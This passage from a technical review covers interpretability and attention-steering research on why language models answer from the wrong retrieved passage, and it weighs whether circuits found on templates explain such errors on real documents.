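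The method needs about 25 runs of the model per question and takes 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for a single run. It restored the right answer on 71 to 81 percent of the questions the model got wrong because of distractors, while blocking the known distractor restored it on 90 to 94 percent.

Simpler defences were less reliable. Instructing the model to ignore irrelevant information barely changed accuracy. Having the model rewrite the case without irrelevant material raised Llama's accuracy by 15.0 points but Qwen's by only 2.8. Rewriting took 3 to 4 seconds and helped little when the distractor remained. Even when a model identifies a distractor, it may still use it. In one written chain of reasoning, Llama labelled the parrot a red herring and then used it as a clue.

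EXCISE would have trouble with the Halden passages. Its first step finds the source of an answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the model answers "Ruth", blocking her passage should weaken that answer most, so this step would find the source of the error, but it would select Peter's passage in the same way if the model answers "Peter". The second step is supposed to separate the two cases, but the three passages describe similar companies and are too alike for one to stand out. The medical results also suggest this problem, since the threshold test most often missed distractors about someone other than the patient, perhaps because a relative's medical history resembles the rest of the case. A version for retrieved passages would probably have to compare each passage with the question rather than with the other passages.

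### Scaling attention toward a marked passage

Instead of blocking the wrong passage, one can strengthen attention to the right one. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced a method called PASTA for text that a user has marked as important. In selected heads, it multiplies the attention on all unmarked tokens by a small number α and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. If the marked text had a share m of a head's attention, its new share is

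m / (m + α · (1 − m))

The researchers used α = 0.01. With m = 0.1, this raises the share from 10 to about 92 percent. To choose the heads, they steered each one separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept the heads that worked well on every task. Steering all the heads together gave worse results.

One of their tests uses a prompt stating that someone previously played basketball professionally but now plays baseball, followed by a question about the person's sport. LLaMA-7B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 58.5 percent of cases. With the new fact marked, this rose to 99.6 percent, or 98.8 percent when the researchers chose the heads without using this task. The old answer is also in the model's memory, so the model has to overcome that memory as well as the rival statement in the prompt. The test shows that the model usually prefers the right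 answer once enough attention goes to it. Because the user marked the sentence containing that answer, the test doesn't show whether the model could have found the sentence unaided.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, developed a faster successor called SEKA. It changes the key vectors of the marked tokens before the model computes attention:

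k(new) = k + g · M · k

Here g sets the strength of the change, and M picks out the part of the key that lies along certain directions. The researchers learned these directions by pairing the same text with relevant and irrelevant questions. They applied the change only in heads whose keys shifted noticeably between relevant and irrelevant questions. For prompts with an old and a new fact, the table gives the share on which the model preferred the new one.

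| Model | No marking | Asterisks around the new fact | PASTA | SEKA | SEKA with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0% | 56.2% | 92.7% | 99.1% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6% | 45.5% | 76.8% | 98.9% | 86.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.3% | 48.7% | 68.3% | 98.9% | 63.1% |

In Qwen3-8B, random directions worked almost as well as the learned ones, so much of the gain came from changing the marked tokens' keys in suitable heads, whatever the direction. The learned directions mattered far more in Gemma.

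A harder test used 30 passages, only one of which held the answer. Marking roughly passages 5 to 25 raised Qwen3's accuracy when the right passage was among them. Marking all 30 helped mainly when the right passage was at the beginning or end, and sometimes lowered accuracy when it was in the middle. PASTA generally lowered accuracy whichever passages the researchers marked. Marking a range thus helps offset position bias, as calibration does, but it can't distinguish the right passage from the other marked passages.

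SEKA added 0.03 seconds to an average run of 0.55 seconds on long prompts. PASTA added 1.03 seconds and nearly doubled memory use in batches of ten, because it needs the full table of attention weights, which efficient implementations never store.

### Choosing the passage automatically

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, compared steering with and without knowledge of the right passage. They gave Llama-3.2-3B one relevant document and 19 irrelevant ones, and looked for the attention heads that attended most to the relevant document while the model wrote its answer.

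When the answer was right, the top five heads put 27 to 29 percent of their attention on the relevant document and, on average, no more than 13 percent on any single irrelevant one. When the answer was wrong, they put 8 to 11 percent on the relevant document and about twice as much, 18 to 20 percent, on the irrelevant document with the most attention, as one would expect when a model answers from the wrong passage.

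To test cause and effect, researchers raised the relevant document's share of attention from π to π^τ, with τ below 1. With τ = 0.1, for example, a share of 0.2 becomes about 0.85. Doing this in the top 20 heads raised accuracy from 59.0 to 91.6 percent. The model reached only 84.7 percent when given the relevant document alone, so the extra attention did more than cancel the distraction. Making the same change in 600 of the model's 672 heads lowered accuracy to below 59.0 percent. Reducing attention to the relevant document could lower it to 32.0 percent.

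To avoid having to know which document was relevant, they then trained two vectors for each head, called *focus directions*, that increase attention to relevant documents when added to the head's queries and keys. On new questions, accuracy rose from 59.4 to only 67.1 percent. The additional attention came mostly from the first token of the prompt, where heads tend to put attention they don't otherwise use, while attention to irrelevant documents stayed the same or rose slightly. Adding the vectors at too high a strength lowered accuracy to 45.8 percent.

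The gain also did not carry over reliably to other questions about retrieved text. Zhu and colleagues tried four settings on prompts of 32,000 tokens. The best setting lowered the retrieval score by 0.9 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but raised it by 1.1 points in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.3 points in Ministral-8B. The difference between 91.6 and 67.1 percent on the original task suggests that choosing the passage is harder than making the model use it.

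Other methods also try to make that choice without relying on a user. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports that when models answer wrongly, they tend to attend to retrieved text too early. Its repair weakens attention to that text in the lower layers and strengthens attention among the question's tokens. The repair needs no label for the right passage, but it treats all retrieved text alike, so it could help only indirectly, by giving the model a clearer representation of the question.

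*Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* (2026) uses a separate relevance score to select earlier messages and amplifies attention to them without deleting the others. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes an extension of PASTA in which the model itself picks the sentence to emphasise. It also describes an older method that trains a model to name the spans it needs and hides the rest. All these repairs depend on selecting the right text. If the relevance score were equally high for the passages on Halden Robotics and Halden Foods, the first method would amplify attention to both.

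Lin and colleagues use the model's retrieval heads to choose which text to mask. When the model needs information from the context, their method finds the positions those heads attend to most, keeps a window of text around them visible and masks the rest. This can remove passages that the heads already ignore. But in a wrong-passage error the heads may already be attending to "Ruth", in which case the window would keep her passage and could exclude Peter's.

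## Do circuits found on templates explain errors on real documents?

Most of the circuits in this literature come from short prompts that follow a fixed template. Retrieved documents are longer and less regular, so finding a circuit on templates doesn't show that a model uses it on real documents. Even if the model does use the circuit when reading company reports, its wrong answers about them could come from somewhere else, so the circuit's role in those errors needs its own evidence.

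| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The circuit exists on templates | On template prompts, the circuit alone behaves like the full model |
| The model uses it on real documents | Ablating it there lowers accuracy far more than ablating as many random components |
| It accounts for errors on real documents | On questions the model gets wrong, the circuit alone gives the same wrong name, and changing the circuit repairs the answer |

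Ablating the heads that copy names would probably make the model get many questions about real documents wrong that it now gets right. That would show that right answers depend on those heads, but it would not explain why the model named the founder of another company.

### A circuit that outperforms its model

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its *faithfulness*. In the simplest version,

faithfulness = average margin of the circuit alone / average margin of the full model

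where "the circuit alone" is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. The ideal value is 1. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured it for GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing between two names. They used the original template and two variants that mention the right name again, for instance by adding that Mary was happy before John hands over the drink.

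| Mentions of "Mary" | Margin of full model | Margin of circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit is supposed to find the answer by ruling out the repeated name, so it should do poorly when both names occur twice. Instead, its margin stayed at about 3 while the full model got worse, and the full model's decline accounts for nearly all of the rise in faithfulness.

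The circuit succeeds because of the ablation itself. In the full model, the heads that detect repetition receive information from both the second "John" and the second "Mary". The circuit contains only the connections from the second "John", because only John's name is repeated in the original template. Ablating everything else therefore removes the information that "Mary" is repeated and leaves only the signal against "John". One S-inhibition head split its attention about equally between the two repeated names in the full model, but in the isolated circuit it attended to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary".

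When Nainani and colleagues restored ten connections from the second "Mary", the circuit's margin fell to 1.621 and its faithfulness to 0.765. They also ran a new search on the altered prompts and found the same 26 heads. They conclude that the model reuses the circuit, which is a fair reading of the evidence on heads. But the ten missing connections matter most for explaining errors, because they carry the information that misleads the model. Without them, the original circuit was almost always right on these prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found that a similar extra sentence made the full model err far more often.

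Faithfulness has two other weaknesses. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that the score depends heavily on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) explains that the score can also be misleading on single prompts. There, faithfulness is how far a change of prompt shifts the circuit's preference, divided by how far it shifts the model's. If the model's preference shifts by 0.02 and the circuit's by 0.10, faithfulness is 5, even though the two shifts differ by only 0.08. On one prompt, the score was about 80 away from the ideal value of 1. Extreme scores usually occurred when the model's shift was close to zero.

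When the model makes an error, its margin is negative, which makes the ratio of margins especially hard to interpret. If the full model scores "Ruth" 0.8 higher than "Peter" and the circuit alone scores "Peter" 0.8 higher than "Ruth", faithfulness is −1. Counting how often the circuit and the model give the same name is clearer.

### Different wording, different circuit

A circuit might also depend on the template. Wu and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement, such as "The book on the table", which takes a singular verb. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many connections within each group but hardly any between groups. Circuits also varied with the template in Pythia-160M and on the two-name task.

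They argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because people can phrase the task in countless ways. In one of their examples, an intervention that used a circuit from a different prompt was meant to promote plural verbs but promoted singular ones. A repair that works on "The founder of Halden Robotics is" might likewise fail on "Who started Halden Robotics?"

Low overlap between circuits doesn't prove that the model computes the answer differently, though. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model must continue "A B C D … A B C" with "D", and varied only how common the tokens were. Circuits for rare and common tokens differed in structure, but connections specific to one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest,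 the connections shared across most kinds of token recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of token returned different circuits.

Their tests distinguished the two mechanisms in small models they had trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, so the tests could detect a real difference. But the tests varied the tokens and not the wording, so the main result doesn't rule out separate mechanisms for separate templates. To find out, researchers would have to check whether a circuit found on one template reproduces the model's answers on another.

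The same heads can also respond to different signals on different prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced which signals cause each head to attend where it does, one prompt at a time. On the two-name task, GPT-2's circuits depended strongly on the order of the names, and Pythia-160M's on smaller changes in wording. Heads received systematically different signals in different clusters of prompts. So even if the heads found on a template are active on a real document, they may not be choosing the name in the same way.

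The layout of a prompt seems to matter more than the phrasing of its instructions. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studied models that rate text from 1 to 5. Rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as using a different half of the data. When the researchers also renamed field labels, such as "Premise" to "Statement A", the overlap between circuits fell by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. In the case with the least overlap, the circuits shared only 17.7 percent of their connections but 45.1 percent of their components. Prompts with retrieved passages often have labels too, such as "Document 3", so changing the layout could change the circuit researchers find even if the passages stayed the same. However, these models were rating text and did not have to find a name in it.

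### From templates to natural text

Some circuits carry over to ordinary text. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found 18 neurons and one attention head that carry most of the information about subject–verb agreement along one route in Pythia-1b. On the template used to find them, averaging out these components removed 78 percent of the model's preference for the right verb form. Replacing their activations with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number moved the preference 83 percent of the way to the other form. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, the figures were 73 and 82 percent.

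The circuit did not transfer to templates with an added adverb. The fully trained model's remaining agreement errors occurred when another noun had the opposite number from the subject, as in "The key to the cabinets". This resembles choosing the wrong founder. But the two percentages are averages over all sentences, so they don't show whether the circuit produces those errors.

Heads that copy from context in simple tasks also affect performance on more realistic text. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) used synthetic sequences to identify four induction heads in the model OLMoE. On web text, ablating them harmed the prediction of repeated material about 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads in the same layers. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), masking retrieval heads found on artificial search tasks cut a vision-language model's score on long documents from 48.2 to 5.7 percent,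 while masking random heads cut it to 32.2 percent. The intrusion-head mask of Kukreja and colleagues, chosen on simple factual questions, also recovered about half of the lost accuracy on HotpotQA.

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, avoided fixed templates. They took 1,000 factual questions, had a language model write a passage for each, and replaced the answer in it. One passage placed Seattle's Space Needle in New York. To find the components that the model needs to answer from the passage, they patched in activations from a version with an unrelated subject and answer.

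Patching about ten heads reduced the average probability of the passage's answer to below 5 percent. This does not show that those heads could produce the answer by themselves. Answers from memory depended on more than 30 heads, with little overlap between the two sets. Ablating the circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating a random circuit on established question sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, and a version of Natural Questions with substituted answers.

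One head in the circuit attended so sharply to the answer that Basu and colleagues used it to locate the source. For each token of the model's answer, their method selects the text that the head attends to most. On HotpotQA, it scored about 20 percent higher than other ways of finding the source. Adding the selected text to the prompt raised question-answering accuracy by up to 9 percent.

This is good evidence that the model uses the circuit on real documents, but the tests did not separate right answers from wrong ones. They compared the text the head selected with the text known to contain the right answer. If the model wrongly answered "Ruth", the head would score well for selecting Peter's passage, which contains the right answer, even though the error came from Ruth's. The head also attended strongly to the answer in the passage when the model answered from memory, so its attention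 doesn't always show where an answer came from.

### Do circuits reproduce the model's mistakes?

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested directly whether circuits make the same errors as their models. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 two-name prompts. The researchers ran the circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand, and circuits from three automatic search methods, on these errors and on a sample of 10,000 prompts the model got right. The table shows how often each circuit agreed with the model, with everything outside the circuit replaced by average activations.

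| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement on right answers | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Each prompt has only two candidate names, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's error gives the right one. The hand-built circuit did this on about 85 percent of the prompts that the model got wrong. All three search methods were designed to match the model's output, including its mistakes, so a preference for right answers in the search can't explain the result.

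The results here also depend on the type of ablation. Replacing activations with those from another prompt raised the hand-built circuit's agreement on errors to 40.6 percent, but lowered its agreement on correct answers to 91.2 percent and its faithfulness to 0.644. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) had found that this circuit can behave quite differently from the full model on ordinary prompts.

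Part of the gap arises because errors tend to have narrow margins, so a small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with right answers that had equally narrow margins. On hard science questions, one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B matched 80.0 percent of all right answers and 54.9 percent of errors, but only 46.7 percent of the right answers with narrow margins. The gap disappeared in that case, but it remained in every test of the two-name task.

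Some circuits reproduced errors fairly well. In one task, a small model reads the argument names of a Python function and predicts the next one in a half-written description. One automatically found circuit matched 69.4 percent of the model's errors and 65.6 percent of its right answers. This task is somewhat closer to the Halden question because the prompt contains more than two names of the same kind.

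To find the missing causes of GPT-2's errors, Zhang and colleagues then added attention heads to the hand-built circuit at particular token positions and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts. Agreement on errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 percent. Random additions of the same structure reached 17 to 41 percent on errors, and simply favouring the repeated name reached 20 percent.

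The extended circuit reproduced 137 more errors than the original circuit. In 120 of them, changing only the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the later name-copying heads was enough to make the original circuit choose the wrong name. The later heads still copied names, but the changed signal led them to copy the wrong one. Much of the change came from the object in the sentence, which seems irrelevant to the choice of name. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from an object such as "bone" with information from "snack", the circuit returned to the right name in 107 cases.

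If wrong-passage answers arise in the same way, experimenters could correctly identify the main heads in a Halden circuit and still not explain the error. A detail elsewhere in a document might disturb those heads through connections that the experimenters removed because they rarely matter on clean prompts.

### What templates leave out

Real documents have features that templates usually exclude, and several of them would make the standard measurements fail.

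| Feature | Halden example | Difficulty for circuit studies |
|---|---|---|
| Names of several tokens | Peter Lang and Peter Lund | The first token is the same, so the choice comes later |
| Aliases | "Lang" or "the company's first engineer" | Exact matching can count a right answer as wrong |
| Partial matches | A passage on Halden Robotics Europe | Two passages fit the company's name |
| Facts spread over sentences | "Halden Robotics opened in 2009. Lang had founded it with a loan." | The name and the company have no single link in one clause |
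| Unequal passages | One of 40 words, another of 600 | Token positions don't line up for patching |
| Reasoning before the answer | The model discusses all three founders first | The last token may copy the model's own text |

The filler-text test of binding lengthened the text, but its short clauses still stated each fact in a fixed form. Real documents can be both long and varied in how they refer to people. If a long passage introduces Lang by his full name and later uses only "he", the model has to connect the pronoun, the company and the founder before any copying head can use the link.

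Generated reasoning changes where an experimenter should look for the error. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* tested different heads depending on whether the model reasoned first. It measured the accuracy of the final answer when the model did not reason, and otherwise whether the model wrote the correct next entity as it worked through a list. The heads tested in the reasoning case attended to that entity's record. A reasoning model may therefore make the decisive error when it first writes that Ruth Cole founded Halden Robotics, long before the final answer.

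### Evidence on natural errors and reasoning models

None of the circuit studies starts from a collection of wrong-passage answers about real documents. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* studies a closely related subject, how retrieved evidence passes through a model's circuits. It finds that failing models attend to retrieved text too early, but this doesn't identify which passage supplied a wrong name. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most of the successful mechanistic explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. The failure it examines is also different, because its agents hallucinate elements of web pages rather than answer with an entity from the wrong passage.

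Studies of reasoning provide some causal evidence on errors. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) located the heads behind right and wrong predictions at the tokens where longer chains of reasoning go wrong. The two sets shared a group of heads but otherwise hardly overlapped. Switching off single heads from the error set corrected wrong predictions and left right ones intact. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) used patching to show that a small set of heads in the reasoning model R1-Llama-8B influences whether the model answers from recall or from its reasoning. Neither experiment made the model choose between competing passages. Lee and colleagues did study a reasoning model with distracting text, but their evidence was a correlation between attention and errors.

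### The missing experiment

A decisive test would start from natural errors and check whether a circuit fixed in advance can predict and repair them:

1. Ask a model questions about real sets of documents. Keep the wrong answers that name an entity of the right type from another passage. The model should answer correctly from the right passage alone and fail without any passages, so that neither poor reading nor memory explains the error.
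2. Match each error with right answers that have a similar number of passages, a similar position for the right passage, and an equally narrow margin between the leading candidates.
3. Find the circuit on templates, fix its components and connections, and only then run it on the documents. Record whether it gives the model's wrong name, the right name or a different wrong name.
4. Change the circuit's activations on errors and right answers alike, and make equally large changes to random heads in the same layers.

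Predicting which wrong name the model will give is a demanding test, because if 20 passages each name a different founder, a random choice among the 19 wrong names would match the model's error only about 5 percent of the time. The circuit should also predict the error better than simple rules do, such as choosing the founder named in the passage most similar to the question.

Patching can still work on passages of unequal length if the second prompt contains the same documents but asks about another company, because everything before the question then lines up. The method of Franco and colleagues needs no second prompt, since it traces a circuit from a single run. When names span several tokens, the measurement should be taken at the first token where the candidates differ.

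The prediction and the repair together narrow down the cause:

| Circuit alone gives | Changing the circuit repairs the error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong name | Yes | The circuit produces the error |
| The same wrong name | No | Other components also promote that name |
| The right name | Yes | Components outside the circuit mislead it |
| The right name | No | The error bypasses the circuit |

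The "Yes" rows count as evidence only if the random changes repair far fewer errors. The results also need to show how often an intervention breaks right answers. *Back to the Question* (2026) does this for distracting images, reporting the share of errors that blocking attention repairs and the share of right answers it breaks. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise switched off heads on 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong code completions and compared the results with switching off random heads.

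The share of errors an intervention repairs and the share of right answers it breaks both matter, because right answers usually outnumber errors. Suppose a model gives 1,800 right answers and 200 wrong-passage answers. An intervention that repairs 60 percent of the errors and breaks 5 percent of the right answers repairs 120 answers and breaks 90. This result would be strong evidence about the cause of the errors, but the model's accuracy would rise by only 1.5 percentage points.
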